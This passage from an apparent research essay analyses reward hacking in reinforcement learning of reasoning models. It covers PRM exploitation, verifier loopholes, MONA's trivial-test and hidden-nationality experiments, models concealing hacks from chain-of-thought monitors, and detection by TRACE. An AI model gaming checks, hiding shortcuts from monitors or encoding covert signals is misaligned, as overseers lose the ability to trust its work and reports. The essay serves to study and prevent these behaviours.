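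Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At step 270, the model trained on the PRM alone began to give responses like "Thank you." or empty ones. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these responses high scores even though they contained no solution. The accuracy in the table comes from the best checkpoint of each run, so it doesn't reflect this failure. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every run that relied only on the PRM.

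Verified answers made training more stable, but the verifier could fail too. Another run combined verified answers with a PRM whose rewards counted double, and the model produced long, repetitive responses that ended in an answer the verifier accepted. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such responses.

### Why localization doesn't close a loophole in the verifier

Comparing siblings by their success rates avoids the failures of learned scorers. But if the verifier accepts something it shouldn't, more precise credit assignment can't correct that error.

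The argument comes from reward shaping, in which a trainer adds rewards along the way to make learning easier. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that one form of shaping never changes which policies are best. The trainer chooses any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds its change at each step to the reward. Without a discount for delay, the total for a solution that starts at prompt $s_0$ and ends at $s_n$ is

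$$R + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = R + \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $R$ is the verifier's reward. If the potential is zero for every finished solution, the total is $R - \Phi(s_0)$. The model can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt, so whatever maximized the verifier's reward before still does.

Advantages sum to $R - V(s_0)$ along a solution, and by the performance difference lemma, using them as step rewards does not change which policy is optimal. If exploiting a loophole is the best way to satisfy the verifier, it remains the best way even when the trainer divides credit perfectly among the steps.

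The condition on finished solutions matters when a PRM supplies the potential. If the trainer leaves the PRM's score of the finished solution in the total, the model can still increase its reward by ending with text that the PRM scores highly. Setting that last potential to zero leaves only the verifier's reward to maximize.

Suppose that after step 2 of the algebra problem the model has a third option, which is to skip the algebra and write a wrong answer in a form that the checker mistakenly accepts. This passes 95% of the time:

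| Next step | Probability | Passes the verifier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.10 | 0.95 | +0.315 |
| Correct expansion | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.215 |
| Sign error | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.535 |

The exploit has the highest advantage. When one continuation from the exploit and one from the correct line have different outcomes, the one from the exploit scores higher 77% of the time. More rollouts make this ranking more certain, and the trainer rewards the exploit.

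The result can look like progress at first. Suppose the trainer repeatedly multiplies each step's probability by $\exp(A/\beta)$ and rescales, as in the advantage-based form of DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$. If the success rates of the three steps stay the same, this happens:

| Round | Model uses the exploit | Passes the verifier | Answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 64% | 54% |
| 1 | 31% | 88% | 58% |
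| 2 | 55% | 91% | 38% |
| 3 | 77% | 93% | 20% |
| 5 | 96% | 95% | 3% |

In the first round, the sign error almost disappears, which raises real accuracy. After that, the model can pass more often only by using the exploit more, but a trainer who watches only the verifier's pass rate still sees steady improvement.

Uniform rewards favour the exploit too, because they have the same best policy as localized rewards. Training with localized rewards may even lead to the exploit sooner. With a uniform reward, the exploit's small advantage over the correct line of reasoning is mixed with noise from the rest of the solution, and comparing responses at the right prefix removes much of that noise.

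The theorem is about the best policy, but real training stops before reaching it. If better credit assignment quickly fixes the model's later algebra mistakes, the honest branch's success rate might rise from 85% to 97% before the model learns to favor the exploit. An exploit that succeeds 95% of the time would then lose the comparison. Localized rewards could therefore reduce hacking on problems that the model can learn to solve reliably. On a problem where honest work succeeds 5% of the time, the same exploit will almost certainly score higher.

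### Judging the method as well as the answer

A judge who reads the two branches can notice that the exploit doesn't solve the problem, which success rates from the same flawed verifier can't show. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this limitation as a loss of information. A verifier that checks only answers gives the same score to a careful derivation and a guess with invented reasoning.

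The best models of Uesato and colleagues made far fewer reasoning errors in solutions with right answers, which is evidence that information about steps can improve reasoning. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found evidence that the problem is common in current models. They checked solutions to hard science and mathematics problems for what they call solution hacking, in which a model gets the right answer by guessing, searching or extrapolating from a few cases instead of deriving it. Such shortcuts made up 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% for olympiad problems and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Depending on the model, they accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers marked correct.

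Their definition of a hack also covers some sound reasoning. In one example, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, tested nearby numbers, and found six primes with the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one factorization into primes, so a matching product proves the answer. Before asking a judge to compare branches, a trainer therefore has to decide whether to accept any sound solution, including this one, or to require a particular skill.

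On a set of hard mathematics problems, the strictest instruction not to use shortcuts lowered the model's accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%, and the model declined to answer 27.3% of the time. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%, so more than half of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

A judge doesn't have to be perfect to change which branch wins. Suppose the trainer subtracts a penalty $c$ whenever the judge flags a branch. If the judge flags the exploit with probability $d$ and the honest branch with probability $f$, the honest branch wins on average when

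$$0.85 - cf > 0.95 - cd, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c\,(d-f) > 0.10$$

Ren and colleagues' automatic judge found 61% of the shortcuts that experts had identified. Their other figures imply that it also flagged about 17% of the clean solutions. At those rates, any penalty above about 0.23 is enough.

But the model also learns which exploits the judge misses. If it moves to versions that the judge flags only 25% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 1.25. At 17%, the judge flags both branches equally often, so no penalty works. The judge is then another learned scorer with the same weaknesses as a PRM.

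One way to limit this is to count the judge's score only when the answer passes the verifier. *ReCode* (2025) does this for programming. Code that passes every test earns a reward of 1 plus a score for the quality of its reasoning, so a model can't make up for broken code with reasoning that scores well. The score also lets the trainer distinguish between solutions when all of them pass, a case in which plain GRPO provides no training signal.

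In the algebra example, suppose the judge scores reasoning from 0 to 1. If it gives the honest branch 0.8 and the exploit 0.2, their expected rewards are $0.85 \times 1.8 = 1.53$ and $0.95 \times 1.2 = 1.14$, so the honest branch earns more. If the judge also gives the exploit 0.8, the exploit's expected reward rises to 1.71 and exceeds the honest branch's. The rule protects correct answers from a bad judge, but it helps with a bad verifier only if the judge can recognize the exploit.

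Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, use a stricter version. They rank the solutions in a group first by whether the verifier accepts them, and use the PRM only to order solutions with the same verdict. They then trained on MATH for three times as long as usual, to see whether the model would exploit the PRM:

| Training | Length of run | Accuracy | PRM score | Tokens per solution |
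|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the two rewards added together | Normal | 76.4 | 0.65 | 410 |
| GRPO on the two rewards added together | Triple | 74.8 | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Normal | 78.1 | 0.64 | 395 |
| G3PO | Triple | 77.6 | 0.77 | 740 |

Both models learned to write longer solutions that the PRM scored higher. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points with the sum and by 0.5 with G3PO. The smaller drop with G3PO is expected from its design, but the mathematics results come from a single run, so a difference this small is weak evidence that the ranking helps.

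The drawback is that if the verifier accepts a wrong solution, that solution ranks above every solution it rejects, whatever their PRM scores. With a weighted sum, a good PRM could partly correct the mistake. And when every solution in a group passes or every one fails, the PRM alone determines the update, so the model can still exploit the PRM in those groups.

### Approval that doesn't depend on outcomes

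A judge can help only if it doesn't base its verdict on outcomes that the model has learned to manipulate. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The trainer scores each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later. Rewards that the model earns in later steps don't count towards earlier ones.

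In one experiment, a model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. An overseer checks that each test is valid and correct but not whether the tests cover the whole task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests, which made its own code easy to pass. Some invented rewards show why:

| Tests the model writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Credit for the tests, ordinary training | Credit for the tests, MONA |
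|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Trivial but correct | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training credits the trivial tests with the easy success that follows, while MONA creates no incentive to favor them. Both methods used the same rewards, and neither could detect the exploit. Across ten runs of each method, the MONA model earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

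In this experiment, ordinary training already gave each step a separate reward, and the model still learned to cheat. Preventing later rewards from being credited to earlier steps stopped the cheating. Comparing sibling continuations doesn't prevent this, because the action value of writing trivial tests includes all the reward the model receives afterwards. The comparison would therefore favour trivial tests, just as ordinary training did.

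The second experiment shows why the source of the approval matters. The model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality detected nothing. With MONA, changing the nationality no longer affected the decisions.

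They then kept the short horizon and changed only the approval. They passed the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the resulting reward, instead of asking a language model to rate the summary. The hidden signals came back. Scoring the summary this way is very close to judging a step by rollouts, so the result supports the claim that an independent judgment adds something that success rates can't.

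The evidence for reasoning in general is still limited, because both language-model experiments had only two steps and the researchers had designed the exploits into the tasks. MONA also can't prevent single-step exploits. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that simply returns the expected outputs. The checker exploit in the algebra example also takes a single step, so it would survive unless the overseer recognized it.

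The method can also make a model less capable, because the model learns only plans that the overseer can see are good. It is unlikely to discover a good move that no expert would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for early 2025 systems and intended it for models whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

### When the judge reads the model's reasoning

A judge of soundness usually has to rely on what the model writes. If the trainer penalizes shortcuts that appear in the reasoning, the model can stop either using them or mentioning them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety for that model. As part of that work, Google estimated what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning.

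Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyzes an existing training run that was small and didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

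If these figures use the same measure of hacking, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A trainer who judged the run by the 61% drop in vocabulary would have thought the model was hacking less.

In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training signal, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop in mentions in the first run. The comparison doesn't show that it also caused the increase in hacking, because the passage doesn't report how often the model hacked in the second run.

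When a trainer compares branches, it is safer to judge only the solution the model presents and leave its private reasoning out of the reward. A proof has to be written out in full, so a model can't improve its score by omitting a step the judge needs. This works less well when the model gives only a final answer, because the only sign of a shortcut may be in the private reasoning.

### Using success rates to detect a hack

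Success rates can help detect an exploit, although they don't establish that it is one. A model that exploits a loophole often has its answer long before it finishes reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) use this in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* to detect hacking that the model doesn't mention. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and measures how often the verifier accepts the answer. The area under the curve of acceptance rate against reasoning length is large when early answers already pass.

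This differs from $V$, which lets the model continue reasoning. An honest model may have a high $V$ from the start on an easy problem, but it usually can't give the right answer until it has done most of the reasoning.

Wang and colleagues trained models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one mathematics task, the correct answer was disguised as the problem's ID number, and in another, the verifier accepted any negative number. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of hacks it finds with the share of its alarms that are right, and has a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model with answers hidden in the prompt, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the reasoning. In programming, TRACE scored 0.6 and the larger model scored less than 0.1.

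The method works only if the exploit is easier than the task and the model writes out some reasoning. A legitimate solution can also look suspicious if the model reaches the answer immediately. Wang and colleagues set the threshold using the model's average score before training, when they assumed it hadn't learned to hack. A trainer could use the same measurement to choose which branches a more expensive judge should read.

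### A direct test

None of these studies uses the same verifier to compare how often a model hacks under localized and uniform rewards. MONA comes closest, but it changes how many later rewards count toward each step, and both of the methods it compares use step rewards. The PRM experiments change both what the model can exploit and how credit is assigned.

The loophole tasks from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* would suit a direct comparison. Each has a flawed verifier for training and a way to recheck the result without the loophole, so the trainer can count a hack as any solution that passes only because of the loophole. Starting from the same model, the trainer would run three kinds of training with equal compute:

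| Training | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | How often the model hacks with a uniform reward |
| Sibling comparisons scored by the flawed verifier | The effect of localization alone |
| The same comparisons, with a judge of soundness as well | The effect of new information |

The trainer should compare hacking rates at equal verifier pass rates as well as at equal compute. A method that learns faster will usually find the exploit sooner, so it would look worse at any fixed step even if it led to the same behaviour. If the shaping argument is correct, the first two methods will hack about equally often after enough training. A persistently lower rate for sibling comparisons would suggest that better credit assignment had made honest solutions competitive before the exploit became dominant.

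Each method needs several runs, because chance can decide whether a model finds a loophole early. The tasks should range from problems the model can nearly solve to ones far beyond it, since localization is most likely to help on the easier ones. For the third method, experts should check solutions that the judge approved, to find out whether the model stopped hacking or only learned to hide it from the judge.
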